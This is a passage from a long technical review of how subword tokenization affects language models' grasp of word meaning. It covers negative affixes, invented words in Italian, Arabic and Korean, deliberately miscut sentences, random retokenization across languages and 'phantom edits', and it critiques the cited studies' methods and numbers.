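Similarity scores are a poor test of whether a model distinguishes opposites. "Happy" and "unhappy" turn up in the same kinds of sentence, so a model can give them nearly the same vector and still score well on average. The BERT experiments hardly tested affixes either, because the stem alone was usually enough to classify a word or a title. The stem is less likely to be enough when a word has a negative affix. Two letters turn "intended" into "unintended", and if a tokenizer joins them to part of the stem, the model never receives "un" as a token.

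A model may have learned the meaning of "unintended" as a whole word, in which case it hardly matters where the tokenizer splits it. Some researchers therefore also test models on invented words, whose meanings a model has to work out from the pieces.

### How often tokenizers keep the affix

Truong and colleagues took 2,089 negated English words from a dictionary that marks each word's negative affix, and 2,055 counterparts without negation, such as "intended" for "unintended". They called a segmentation correct if the affix is its own token, under-segmented if the affix is part of a longer token, and over-segmented otherwise.

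T5's tokenizer did best, keeping the affix in 75% of the words. GPT-4's kept it in 67%, Llama 2's in 66% and BERT's in 52%. Most failures were under-segmentation. For instance, tokenizers often merge the "il-" of "illogical" with the next letter to form "ill", and the "a-" of "asymmetric" with the next letter to form "as".

The label depends only on the affix. A tokenizer that cut "undesirable" into un, des, ira, ble would get full credit even though it split the stem in the wrong places, so these percentages are not comparable with the alignment scores in the earlier experiments.

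### Asking whether a word is negated

The main test is a true-or-false question about whether a word contains negation. Truong and colleagues gave it to Flan-T5 (an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 trained to follow instructions), Llama 2 (13 billion parameters), and GPT-4. The zero-shot prompt contained only the question, while the few-shot prompt added an explanation of what counts as negation and two solved examples.

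| Model | Affix kept | Zero-shot: negated words | Zero-shot: others | Few-shot: negated words | Few-shot: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 75% | 86.7% | 97.6% | 85.5% | 99.3% |
| Llama 2 | 66% | 70.7% | 77.0% | 76.7% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4 | 67% | 78.3% | 99.4% | 89.0% | 99.7% |

Flan-T5 has the best tokenizer and scored highest in the zero-shot test, but its tokenizer may not be the reason. GPT-4 gained almost 11 points on negated words when it was given a better explanation of the task, even though each word was split into exactly the same tokens. Much of its initial error came from misunderstanding the question.

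Five smaller models, which the researchers fine-tuned on 80% of the words and tested on the rest, show even less of a link.

| Model | Affix kept | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 51.6% | 94.9% |
| RoBERTa | 61.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-2 | 61.4% | 93.8% |
| XLNet | 70.7% | 93.2% |
| ALBERT | 73.7% | 94.5% |

BERT has the worst tokenizer on this measure and the highest accuracy, but the models' accuracies span less than two points and their order could easily be due to chance. For the three large models, Truong and colleagues saw somewhat more correct cuts among the right answers and more buried affixes among the wrong ones, but they found no statistically significant correlation between correct cuts and correct answers.

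The large models were right only about half the time when every affix counted equally, regardless of how many words contained it. Their much higher scores over all words must therefore come from the affixes that appear in many words.

### What GPT-4 got wrong

GPT-4 made 235 errors in the few-shot version. Nearly all were negated words that it took for ordinary ones. Truong and colleagues sorted them by hand, and their percentages work out to these counts:

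| Kind of word | Errors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses an action | 50 | divest, diverge, detach |
| Reverses a direction | 48 | outdoors, descending, downstairs |
| Plain negation | 40 | illicit, immortal, informality |
| Falls short of something | 31 | hypoglycemia, inferior, underpay |
| Mistake in the dictionary | 25 | uncle, intense, increment |
| Negated but positive | 19 | fearless, indispensable, unselfishly |
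| Rare word | 11 | asyndetic, abactinal, syncategorem |
| Wrongness | 11 | infamy, malignant, misconstruction |

The dictionary counts "downstairs" as a negated word because it is the opposite of "upstairs", but many English speakers would classify it as not negated, as GPT-4 did. The reversals and shortfalls make up 129 of the 235 errors, and another 25 are words like "uncle" that should not have been in the list. Splitting a word in the wrong place is a plausible cause only for the errors on plain negations and rare words, which total 51, or about 2.4% of the negated words. That is a rough guess, since the paper doesn't break the error types down by segmentation.

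### Adding a hyphen

Truong and colleagues then put a hyphen between the affix and the stem of the negated words, so that "unintended" became "un-intended", and asked the few-shot question again. The hyphen stops the tokenizer from merging the two parts.

| Model | Affix kept: normal | Affix kept: hyphen | Accuracy: normal | Accuracy: hyphen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 75% | 97% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
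| Llama 2 | 66% | 98% | 76.7% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4 | 67% | 93% | 89.0% | 91.6% |

All three models improved, Llama 2 by 19 points. This is about the easiest fix for someone who can't change a model's tokenizer, and DelBERT used the same method on BERT. It requires knowing where the affix ends, and a careless program would also split "uncle" into "un-cle".

Better cuts probably explain only part of the gain from the hyphen. Suppose errors are equally common in well-cut and badly cut words, as the lack of correlation suggests. Llama 2 missed 23.3% of the negated words, and its tokenizer failed to keep the affix in 34.2% of them, so about 8% of the words had both problems. Fixing every cut would then reduce errors by about 8 points, but adding the hyphen reduced them by 19. The same calculation for Flan-T5 gives 3.6 points, against an actual gain of 9.3. For GPT-4 it gives 3.6 against 2.6, so better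 cuts could explain the whole gain. The even spread is an assumption, and errors are slightly more common in badly cut words, but the hyphen seems to have helped Llama 2 and Flan-T5 in some other way too. The likely explanation is that it marks the prefix, much as it would for a human reader.

The researchers tried hyphens only on negated words. If a hyphen simply made a model more likely to answer "true", accuracy on this list would rise even if the model understood the words no better. A hyphenated word that isn't negated, such as "de-serve", would have been a good control.

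### Real affixes on invented words

The test with invented words gives some evidence against that. Truong and colleagues combined 11 made-up adjectives, including "roagly", "vibble" and "drok", with 40 negative and 40 other affixes. This produced 880 hyphenated words, such as "dis-roagly" and "auto-roagly", and the tokenizers kept the negative affixes whole. The researchers used the few-shot question, with a note that the words were invented.

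| Model | Negative affix | Other affix |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 62.7% | 96.4% |
| Llama 2 | 57.5% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4 | 43.4% | 100% |

The models almost never called "auto-roagly" negated, so the hyphen alone doesn't make them answer "true". They did badly on the negative affixes, even though the words were split in the right place. GPT-4 was the best of the three models on real words but the worst on the invented ones.

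Most of the errors involve affixes such as "a-", "di-", "ef-", "para-" and "re-", whose meaning depends on the word they join. Truong and colleagues conclude that recognising negation takes knowledge of the word as well as the affix. That seems right, but the answer key is also rather harsh. It counts "re-vibble" as negated, though most people would presumably take it to mean "vibble again". Nobody gave the 880 items to human volunteers, so we can't tell how far GPT-4's 43.4% is below a sensible reader's score.

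Hyphens helped with real words, but cleanly separated affixes weren't enough for invented ones. This may be because the models already know most real negated words, and the hyphen helps them connect the spelling with that knowledge. They have no such knowledge of an invented word like "dis-roagly".

Truong and colleagues also tested the opposite mistake, in which the tokenizer produces a negative affix that isn't there. They collected 330 words without negated meaning whose first or last token in T5's segmentation looks like a negative affix. Flan-T5 judged 95.8% of them correctly. Most of its roughly 14 errors were words such as "unidirectional" and "univalent", where the tokenizer splits the prefix "uni" after "un". Gow-Smith and colleagues had worried about the same kind of false affix in "unicycle", but it rarely misled the model in this test.

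### Negated words in sentences

Negative affixes affect what a sentence means, so Truong and colleagues tested models on sentiment, starting with the dictionary's negated words by themselves. All three models classified the negative words almost perfectly but struggled with the rest. Flan-T5 and Llama 2 called too many neutral words negative, and GPT-4 often called positive words neutral. Some of these errors come from treating negation as disapproval, which is wrong for words such as "incredible".

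They then tested sentences from two collections of film reviews. Accuracy on sentences with a negated word was about the same as on the rest in one collection and higher in the second. Replacing each negated word with "not" plus the stem, so that "uninteresting" became "not interesting", lowered accuracy slightly in both. If bad splits hid the negation, the replacement should have raised accuracy, because "not" is a separate token. But the replacement sometimes changes the meaning, as when "incredible" becomes "not credible", and reviews usually contain several other signs of the writer's opinion.

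The more recent *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) compares negative affixes with separate negative words. It tests a large version of BERT on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain a negation. The model answered 47.0% correctly when the negation was an affix, 46.9% when it was a single word such as "not", and 44.6% when it was a phrase such as "no longer". BERT's tokenizer is poor at keeping negative affixes intact, yet the model did about as well with them as with single words. However, all three scores are low, which left little room for a difference to show.

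Tan and Blanco then trained BERT further on pairs of neighbouring Wikipedia sentences. BERT saw only the first sentence and had to predict whether the second contained a negation. Training on affixes raised its overall accuracy on CondaQA from 46.8% to 50.1%, compared with 48.3% for training on single words. This gain does not show that BERT learned to cope with badly cut affixes, because it never had to read the affix it was predicting.

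### Invented Italian words

Chen and colleagues test meaning more openly, using invented words that a program generated to look like Italian. They reuse two experiments, each with 60 native Italian speakers as volunteers. In the first, volunteers matched a real word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism), with one of two invented words, such as "enfi" and "mavinchi". In the second, volunteers matched an invented word, such as "troganerio", with one of two real words, such as "plotone" (platoon) and "assessore" (a local councillor).

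The five models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, and the Italian-trained Minerva. Each answered every question three times, and Chen and colleagues compared its majority answer with each volunteer's choice. They used a plain prompt and one that told the model to answer as a young native speaker. The table gives the percentage agreement, with the plain prompt first.

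| Model | Two invented options | Two real options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.2 / 53.8 | 56.4 / 59.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.3 / 52.2 | 58.9 / 55.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.5 / 52.8 | 55.5 / 58.3 |
| o4-mini | 56.1 / 54.2 | 57.8 / 58.5 |
| Minerva | 58.8 / 54.8 | 50.7 / 44.3 |
| fastText | 66.3 | 58.1 |

When the options were real words, the four general models did about as well as fastText, and each was reliably above chance with at least one prompt. When the options were invented words, only Minerva was reliably above chance, and its lead became borderline when the comparison included only the questions that all five models had answered properly. The persona made no significant difference.

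FastText's score of 66.3% is close to the highest a program could be expected to reach, because the volunteers often disagreed with each other. By the study's measure of disagreement, a typical question split them about 70 to 30, so even a program that always picked the majority answer would match individual people only about 70% of the time. With two invented options and the plain prompt, GPT-4o and o4-mini gave the same answer in all three runs on 32% of the questions, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

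Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap, tokenization and too little Italian in the training data, and call both speculative. They add that the two may be connected, because a vocabulary built mostly from English text will split Italian words less sensibly. They didn't compare well-split words with badly split ones, and 50 questions per experiment would hardly have been enough to do so.

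The case for tokenization is weaker than the first column suggests, for two reasons. First, the items were chosen using fastText, with the "related" option being the one whose fastText vector is closer to the target. The volunteers followed the same cue, which is a real finding, but the test contains the kind of evidence that fastText picks up. Second, the models also had to interpret an invented word split into pieces in the second experiment, and there they did as well as fastText.

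### Invented Arabic roots

In Arabic, the link between splitting words in the right places and forming them correctly looks weaker still. In *Morphemes Without Borders*, Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a three-consonant root, such as k-t-b, and a pattern of vowels and extra letters, and asked them to combine the two into a word. Some roots were real, and 20 were invented, each combined with five patterns.

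GPT-4 and GPT-4o did best on all the tasks, even though GPT-4's tokenizer cuts Arabic words into more than three tokens on average and only 23% of its cuts fall on a morpheme boundary. Two Arabic models, Fanar and ALLaM, failed to generalise to the invented roots. Fanar is the only one of the seven models whose developers built morphemes into the tokenizer, and ALLaM's tokens matched whole morphemes best. Alakeel and colleagues conclude that aligning tokens with morphemes is neither necessary nor sufficient for this skill.

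"Not sufficient" is fair, but "not necessary" is less certain because the models differ in much more than their tokenizers. Fanar and ALLaM have 9 and 7 billion parameters and GPT-4 is presumably far larger, so its size may have made up for its poor word splits. The task also tests form, since a model has to know how a root is spelled to fit its letters into a pattern. Short tokens might help with that, whatever their effect on meaning.

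### Words chosen to be miscut

All these tests choose words without regard to how they will be split, and check the splits afterwards. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization*, instead wrote sentences that a tokenizer would probably split wrongly. They started from tokens in the vocabularies of open models and added letters around them to induce a wrong split. For example, "moves table" written without the space becomes "move" and "stable". They then tested whether the model misread the sentence by asking, for instance, what the man who "movestable to another place" is doing.

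Chinese suits this method better because it has no spaces between words. One item reads 多吃葡萄牙会疼, roughly "eat a lot of grapes and your teeth will hurt". The characters for "grapes" (葡萄) and "tooth" (牙) together form the word for "Portugal" (葡萄牙). The question is what the sentence warns against.

Wang and colleagues wrote 44 Chinese and 14 English items by hand. For a larger Chinese set they searched the vocabulary of the model Qwen-7B for pairs of words that hide a third, had GPT-4 write the sentences, and kept 231. These are the shares of wrong answers:

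| Model | English, by hand | Chinese, by hand | Chinese, generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64% | 61% | 43% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | not tested | 80% | 40% |
| Qwen-7B | not tested | 91% | 80% |

GPT-4o's higher error rate on the handwritten items is weak support for Wang and colleagues' view that newer models had made no progress on the problem. In English the difference is one question out of 14, and GPT-4o did better than GPT-4 on the generated set. The rates also don't show how often models fail on ordinary text, because the researchers designed the items to cause failures and their filter favoured sentences that had already misled a model.

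The English items have a worse problem because they leave out spaces. "How fathercat is" would confuse a person too, and the study didn't test the same items with the spaces restored, so it doesn't show how much of the harm comes from splitting the text in the wrong place and how much from the missing space. The Chinese items are better evidence because they are ordinary written Chinese.

The two Qwen models are the most informative comparison. They share one Chinese vocabulary, and on the generated items the larger model made half as many errors. The researchers looked at the questions that only the larger model got right and found that both models had received the same wrong tokens. Whatever the larger model did better, it did after the tokenizer had made its mistake. (It also belongs to a later generation, so size may not be the whole reason.)

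Batsuren, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Subword Tokenization*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about older models. They call a segmentation "alien" if at least two of its pieces have no meaningful connection to the word, such as "j" and "ogging" for "jogging". They fine-tuned ALBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on tasks such as deciding whether a definition fits a word. All the models generalised worse to words with alien segmentations than to words split along morpheme boundaries. However, the two groups contain different words, so, as in all studies that use a tokenizer's natural cuts, other differences between the words could explain the result.

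### Models released in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a test of negative affixes, or of deliberately miscut words, on models released in 2026. The newest models in the Italian study are from 2025. The nearest thing is a test of new Korean words by Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*. They collected 4,271 recent coinages with the year in which each first appeared, so they could pick out words that are newer than a model's training data. They asked for a definition, first from the word alone and then with one sentence that uses it. These are the shares of correct definitions for words that appeared after each model's training ended:

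| Model | Word alone | With one sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | 19.5% | 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.2% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 12.5% | 17.4% |

Only 237 of the coinages date from 2025 or 2026, so these figures are based on few words. Still, current models are clearly bad at working out what a new Korean word means from its form alone, and one sentence of context can help a lot.

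Kim and colleagues don't relate the scores to how each tokenizer cuts the words, and for many of the words the cuts may not matter. For example, 갑분싸, a sudden awkward silence, keeps one syllable from each of three longer words, and no segmentation can recover the missing syllables. Across 13 commercial models, definitions based on the word alone were correct 37% of the time for official and institutional terms, which are mostly strings of complete nouns, and 27% of the time for colloquial words, half of which are blends and abbreviations. It seems to matter whether a word's parts are visible at all, apart from where the tokenizer cuts it.

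A rerun of the older English tests would be easy to interpret at least for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) groups these models under one tokenization scheme, so all four should receive a word like "unidirectional" in the same pieces, and any difference in their answers would have to come from something else. Comparisons across companies would be harder to interpret because their models can split the same word differently. The same paper counts nine tokens for "antidisestablishmentarianism" in Claude and five in Gemini and Grok.

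## Giving a trained model the same text in different tokens

A model's vocabulary allows many ways to split the same text into tokens. Anyone who can run the model on their own computer can bypass its tokenizer and feed it the same sentence in different tokens. Because the model and the text stay the same, any change in the answers comes from how the text was split.

The new tokens are unfamiliar to the model as well as different, a weakness that FLOTA, another alternative segmentation, also showed in BERT's similarity test. If a model does equally well with the new tokens, the position of the cuts hardly mattered, but a worse score may only mean that the model isn't used to them.

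### Random cuts and single characters

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the standard segmentation with two others. Character-level segmentation uses only single-character tokens. Random segmentation splits each standard token further, choosing uniformly at random among all the ways to spell it with vocabulary entries.

Zheng and colleagues' program gives every segmentation of a token an equal chance of being chosen. Suppose a vocabulary contains the single letters plus ab, le and able. The token able then has five segmentations: able, ab + le, ab + l + e, a + b + le, and a + b + l + e. Picking the first piece evenly from a, ab and able would leave the token whole a third of the time. The program instead weights each first piece by the number of ways to finish the word from there, which is two for a, two for ab and one for able. Each segmentation then has a one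 in five chance.

This procedure only adds cuts and keeps every boundary in the standard segmentation, so it can split "overseas" + "oned" into smaller pieces but can never produce "over" + "seasoned".

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models, which their developers had trained further on requests paired with good replies. The 20 benchmarks covered school science, common sense, general knowledge, mathematics and reading. Retention is the score with the alternative segmentation divided by the score with the standard one, averaged over the benchmarks.

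| Model | Retention, random cuts | Retention, single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 (7 billion) | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These retention figures are high for input that looks nothing like the training data, but they somewhat overstate how well the models did, because they don't account for guessing. On ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions, OLMo fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when it read single characters. That counts as 43% retention, but guessing alone would score 25%, and OLMo kept only about a fifth of its original lead over guessing. Qwen's character-level score on Winograd, where a model has to pick one of two meanings for a pronoun, was 45.8%. That counts as 63% retention, although it is below the 50% expected from guessing.

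GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems with numerical answers, so guessing doesn't help. Qwen fell from 87.3% to 81.2% with random cuts and 78.8% with single characters, and Llama fell from 82.0% to 70.3% and 66.0%. Those drops are close to the averages in the table, so the general pattern holds for these two models. OLMo lost nearly half its score with single characters.

The three models rank in the same order by retention as by ordinary accuracy, and scores generally fell as the text was split into smaller tokens. The alternative tokens helped on a few tasks. Llama counted letters better when it read single characters (73.5% against 66.5%), and its accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the digits were grouped in threes from the right.

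How much a model's performance drops also depends on the task. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model questions split into about four times the usual number of tokens. Its scores fell by 1.2 to 5.2 points on six general benchmarks and by 11.5 points, from 83.8% to 72.3%, on a task about the letters inside words.

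They also fine-tuned a smaller Llama model, with about a billion parameters, on the letter task. When the fine-tuning data used standard segmentations, random cuts at test time lowered its accuracy by 29.8%. When the data included sufficiently varied cuts, its accuracy stayed almost constant however finely they split the test questions, and it did no worse on standard text. At least on this task, most of the loss seems to have come from lack of practice with unusual cuts. A drop under random cuts may therefore overstate the harm that bad cuts do in themselves.

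### Why untuned models write garbled text

Base models, which have been pretrained but not instruction-tuned, do much worse when they have to write. Zheng and colleagues gave them requests split into single characters and measured the share of words in each reply that appear in a list of 10,000 common English words. The best base model scored 31.7%. Asked for a recipe for canjeero, a Somali flatbread, one base model began "I aam glade tio hear tio hear". It continued with similar misspellings about having guests at home, which the request had mentioned.

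The base model's reply is gibberish, but on the right subject. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to base models continuing a text in the style in which it began. If a request in odd tokens resembles one full of typing errors, the likely continuation has typing errors too. An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer in clean prose however the request looks.

They tested both parts of this explanation on Llama 3.1, using 500 words from the list of common words. They asked the model to repeat each word from its letters while correcting any typos, to see if it recognised the word. To see if it took the word for a misspelling, they showed it a correctly spelled word in single characters next to a misspelling in ordinary tokens, such as "farmer" and "farme", and asked which was wrong.

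| Model | Repeats the word correctly | Picks the real misspelling |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 90.8% | 48.2% |
| Instruction-tuned | 92.0% | 55.8% |

Random guessing would score 50% in the second column. Neither version could reliably distinguish an oddly split word from a misspelled one, and the two recovered the word about equally well.

To find out what instruction tuning contributes, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama base model in several ways. With the normal chat format, 78.6% of the words in its replies were on the list. A plain "Question" and "Answer" layout also worked. The figure fell to 7% when they joined request and reply with nothing in between. It was 18% when they kept the chat format but filled it with a passage cut in two, so that the "reply" continued the "request". The model apparently has to learn that the reply comes from a different writer and need not copy the style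 of the request.

The conclusion that both kinds of model grasp the meaning is a bit stronger than the repetition test supports, because a model can get from r, e, v, e, l, a, t, i, o, n to "revelation" by spelling alone. For the instruction-tuned models, the benchmark scores provide the missing evidence, since a model can't answer science questions by copying letters. For base models, the evidence that they grasp the meaning is mostly replies like the one about the flatbread.

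### Partial indifference to the cuts

A model completely unaffected by segmentation would compute the same thing from every tokenization of a text. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) calls this property symmetry and tracks how much of it OLMo 2 develops during training.

In one of their tests, a copying task, the researchers told the model that it would see two identical texts. They cut the first into tokens at random, tokenized the second in the standard way, and measured how well the model predicted the second. Without a first copy, the instruction-tuned OLMo's average uncertainty was about 2.5 nats per token, or a probability of about 8% for the right token. After the randomly cut copy, it was about 0.06 nats, or 94%. The ability grew gradually over pretraining, so it doesn't come from instruction tuning. This fits Zheng and colleagues'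 finding that base models can read such text and fail only at replying to it.

Jain and colleagues also compared the hidden state at the end of a prompt when the prompt was split into tokens in the standard way and at random. In most layers, the difference between the two shrank greatly during training but never disappeared. It grew in the last layer, but this may mean little because that layer only rescales the output of the one before it.

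The remaining gap is large enough to change answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems, OLMo solved many problems less reliably when the text was split into tokens at random, and a few became solvable. For five problems where successes were rare, Jain and colleagues found that between 1 and 13 of 256 random segmentations led to a correct program.

Any small disturbance changes a model's output somewhat, and occasionally the new output is correct, so those successes don't show that the random cuts were a better way to split words. Ordinary random sampling of the output solved more problems than random cuts did, and so did adding typos to the prompt. Jain and colleagues say nobody knows whether specific segmentations help with specific tasks.

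Typing errors did less harm than random cutting, which is somewhat at odds with the idea that an oddly cut word looks misspelled to a model. The comparison is uneven, though, because each typing error changed a single letter of a token in the problem's description, while random cutting could break a token into many pieces and seems to have covered the program code as well.

### Other languages

Most of this work is on English, the language tokenizers handle best. Zheng and colleagues also tested Qwen on two Chinese benchmarks split into single characters, and its scores fell by only two to four points. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, covered 27 languages and six tasks. They drew random segmentations from all the valid ones, including those that move a standard boundary. The table shows the percentage of the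 standard score that each model lost, averaged over languages.

| Task | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Qwen3 (8 billion) | Gemma 3 (12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 27.5 | 19.9 | 7.9 |
| Answers from a passage | 24.4 | 12.0 | 14.7 |
| General knowledge | 20.4 | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| School science | 24.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| Sentence completion | 25.8 | 12.2 | 10.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 20.2 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
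| Average, random cuts | 23.8 | 11.4 | 9.9 |
| Average, single characters | 41.0 | 16.1 | 20.9 |

Llama's average loss of 23.8% is about twice the 12.3% that Zheng and colleagues measured for the same model in English, though they used different tasks and a slightly different method of choosing segmentations. All three models lost comparatively little in English. Qwen3 had large losses in Basque and Hungarian, among other languages, and Llama lost a good deal even in German and French as the text was split into smaller pieces. On the two tasks with free-form answers, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 lost a little less than the 4-billion version, with losses of 10.8% and 16.2% against 14.6% and 21.1%.

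Ghosh and Jyothi link the differences between languages to how many tokens per word the standard tokenizer already uses in each. Their most direct evidence comes from comparing science questions within a language. In English, the model was more likely to get a question wrong after random cutting if the question's words were more heavily split, even after controlling for whether it had answered correctly before. The relation was nearly as strong in Chinese but very weak in Basque and Italian, and they report these figures for only those four languages. The explanation is plausible and has modest support.

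Random cuts make a prompt longer, which could account for some of the loss. To control for this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science questions using only segmentations with at most 5% more tokens than the standard one. They conclude that the gap largely persists. In their figures, which appear to be for Qwen3, the average loss across 24 languages was 2.8 points, compared with about 6.7 for that model with unrestricted random cuts. More than half of the loss therefore disappeared, and nearly all of it did in English (scores of 88.0 before and 87.9 after) and Chinese (86.9 and 86.7). Hungarian still lost 7.8 points and Arabic 5.3. The control is imperfect because a segmentation of nearly the same length usually also keeps more of the familiar tokens.

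A small drop in score doesn't always mean that a model copes well with different segmentations. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Gujarati, out of the main comparison because Qwen's standard tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters. A typical Gujarati sentence has about 13 valid segmentations under Qwen's tokenizer and about 10⁶⁰ under Gemma's. Qwen3's score on Gujarati science questions fell by less than two points, mainly because there were so few other ways to split the text.

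Ghosh and Jyothi also tested sentence meaning more directly, by turning each sentence into a vector and checking whether the nearest sentence in another language was its translation. All three models did worse at this with alternative segmentations, and the drop was largest for Thai. But the test may overstate the loss of meaning, because it used the last token's final hidden state as the vector, and Jain and colleagues found that the differences between segmentations grew in the final layer.

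Fine-tuning on varied segmentations worked less well for Ghosh and Jyothi than for Steger and colleagues. Ghosh and Jyothi used 1,116 English science questions, each in up to 30 segmentations. Accuracy across all languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% on standard text and from 71.8% to 74.8% on randomly cut text. The relative loss from random cuts was 8.5% before fine-tuning and 8.6% after. The model got better at science questions but no less sensitive to the cuts, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the fine-tuning improves robustness. Steger and colleagues used 10,000 examples with ten random segmentations each, so the amount of training data may explain the difference.

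### Phantom edits

Models also write words in alternative tokens. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) bracketed 5% of the words in news articles, leaving out very common ones such as "the", and told models to replace the bracketed words and leave the rest unchanged. They ran more than 11,000 such replacements on open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

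Sometimes the model replaced the word, and sometimes it returned the same word in the same tokens. In other cases it returned the same word in different tokens, which the researchers call a phantom edit. "Unbelievable" went in as one token and came out as un, bel, ievable, and the name "Jubilee" went in as Jub, ilee and came out as J, ub, ilee. Phantom edits occurred in every model family, and larger models still made them.

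Ayoobi and colleagues sort these cases into eight types, one of which is much more common than the rest. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, 72.2% of phantom edits swapped one token for one other token. The researchers attribute this mainly to words such as "February" that have one vocabulary entry with a leading space and another without. About 20% of phantom edits used more tokens than the input, and 2.3% used fewer.

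They think the model "believes" it has replaced the word because the token numbers have changed, and that tokenization therefore hides the model's reasoning ability. The simpler explanation is that the model failed to replace the word, as it did when it returned the same tokens, and happened to copy it using different tokens.

Several things favour the simpler reading, starting with the brackets. A word has no space before it when it follows an opening bracket, but it does in running text. Whether a model keeps or drops the brackets can therefore change which version of the token it needs to copy the word. The study doesn't report how many phantom edits arose this way, but the most common type is what one would expect from it.

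Models also write the same text in different tokens without being asked to. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, sent each prompt to a model 100 times and looked for identical outputs with different token counts. Qwen 2.5 translated a sentence about a Brazilian river into the same German text once in 26 tokens and once in 28, because it split the words for "southeastern" and "Brazil" differently. The two open models tested did this regularly in translation, spell-checking and rephrasing. GPT-5 mini also did it for at least 7% of the prompts in Turkish and Swahili.

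This is only a partial explanation, because the effect was more common in languages with less training data, while the news articles in the replacement task were in English. Chatzi and colleagues also counted only differences in length, so they would have missed the one-for-one swaps that make up most phantom edits.

In a further experiment, Ayoobi and colleagues blocked the tokens that had appeared in phantom edits, so the model could no longer write them. Phantom edits fell to between 0 and 5%, and real replacements became more common. The researchers take this to mean that the models could make real replacements all along. But if a model is about to copy a word and the tokens for that word are blocked, it has to write something else. Most other words that fit the sentence will count as replacements, so the result would look the same whatever the model "believed".

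A third possibility lies between these two. The instruction to replace a word may make its usual token less probable without doing the same to the less common ways of writing it. The model would then produce the alternative tokens more often than in plain copying. That would be a real effect of tokenization, but it would not require the model to hold any belief.

The data to decide this probably exist already, because every output also contains the 95% or so of words that the model only had to copy. If the model wrote those words in new tokens as often as the bracketed ones (setting aside the effect of the brackets), phantom edits are just copying. If the bracketed words changed tokens much more often, the instruction had an effect. Until somebody reports that comparison, the simpler explanation, copying, seems more likely. Either way, a phantom edit is weak evidence that the model misunderstood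 a word, because a model that writes un, bel, ievable has still produced the right word.

### What the averages leave out

These results don't show what happens to a rare word like "overseasoned". The benchmarks consist mostly of common words, which normally have their own tokens, and Zheng and colleagues drew the words for their repetition test from the 10,000 most common in English. When a model gets "farmer" letter by letter, it only has to recognise a word that appeared many thousands of times in its training data. It may have no stored meaning for a rare derived word, so how the word is split could matter much more.

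Retention also uses the standard segmentation as its baseline. If a model misreads "overseasoned" as something to do with "overseas", and misreads it again after random cuts, its retention on that word is perfect. Retention therefore measures only the harm that new cuts add, but the standard cuts may already be harmful for rare derived words. Zheng and colleagues' random cuts couldn't have exposed this harm because they leave every misplaced boundary in place.

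An average score can hide failures on rare words. If one benchmark question in fifty depends on a rare derived word, and a model gets all of those questions wrong when the words are split differently, its score falls by at most two percentage points, well within the spread between benchmarks in these studies.

There is some evidence that such words behave differently. In *Unlike "Likely", "Unlike" is Unlikely*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) studied how well language models form unseen words by adding affixes. Models did poorly with some kinds of affix, because vocabularies distinguish pieces that begin a word from pieces inside one. The largest models did better, as did models given consistently chosen examples in the prompt, but only segmenting words into morphemes brought accuracy close to perfect. The study tested how models produce words, however, and a model could be bad at writing a new derived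 word and still understand it.

A test of understanding would need rare derived words that can be split into the same number of tokens in two ways, one that follows the morphemes and one that doesn't. "Overseasoned" is nearly ideal because it can be split into two tokens as either over + seasoned or overseas + oned, provided the vocabulary contains those pieces. The words should appear rarely or never in the model's training text, so the test needs a model whose training text is public.

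The answer to the question should also depend on the affix, since the stem alone was enough in most of the BERT experiments. One could tell the model that the soup was overseasoned and ask if the cook should have used more salt or less, then ask the same about an underseasoned soup. Only the prefix changes, but the right answer reverses. Common pairs such as "overpaid" and "underpaid" would show whether the model can handle this kind of question at all, and how much worse it does when a word it already knows is given in unfamiliar tokens.

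If the model did clearly better with the morpheme cut on rare words but no better on common ones, that would be good evidence that bad cuts distort meaning when the model has no stored meaning for the word. If it did equally well with either cut on both rare and common words, a model of that size could presumably work out a word from its spelling wherever the tokenizer had cut it. None of the benchmark studies above made this comparison.

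## How models rebuild words from pieces in their early layers

Most of the models given text in random pieces or single characters still answered most questions correctly. To do that, a model has to combine the pieces into something like the original words. Researchers call this process detokenization and study it by examining a model's internal values as well as its answers.

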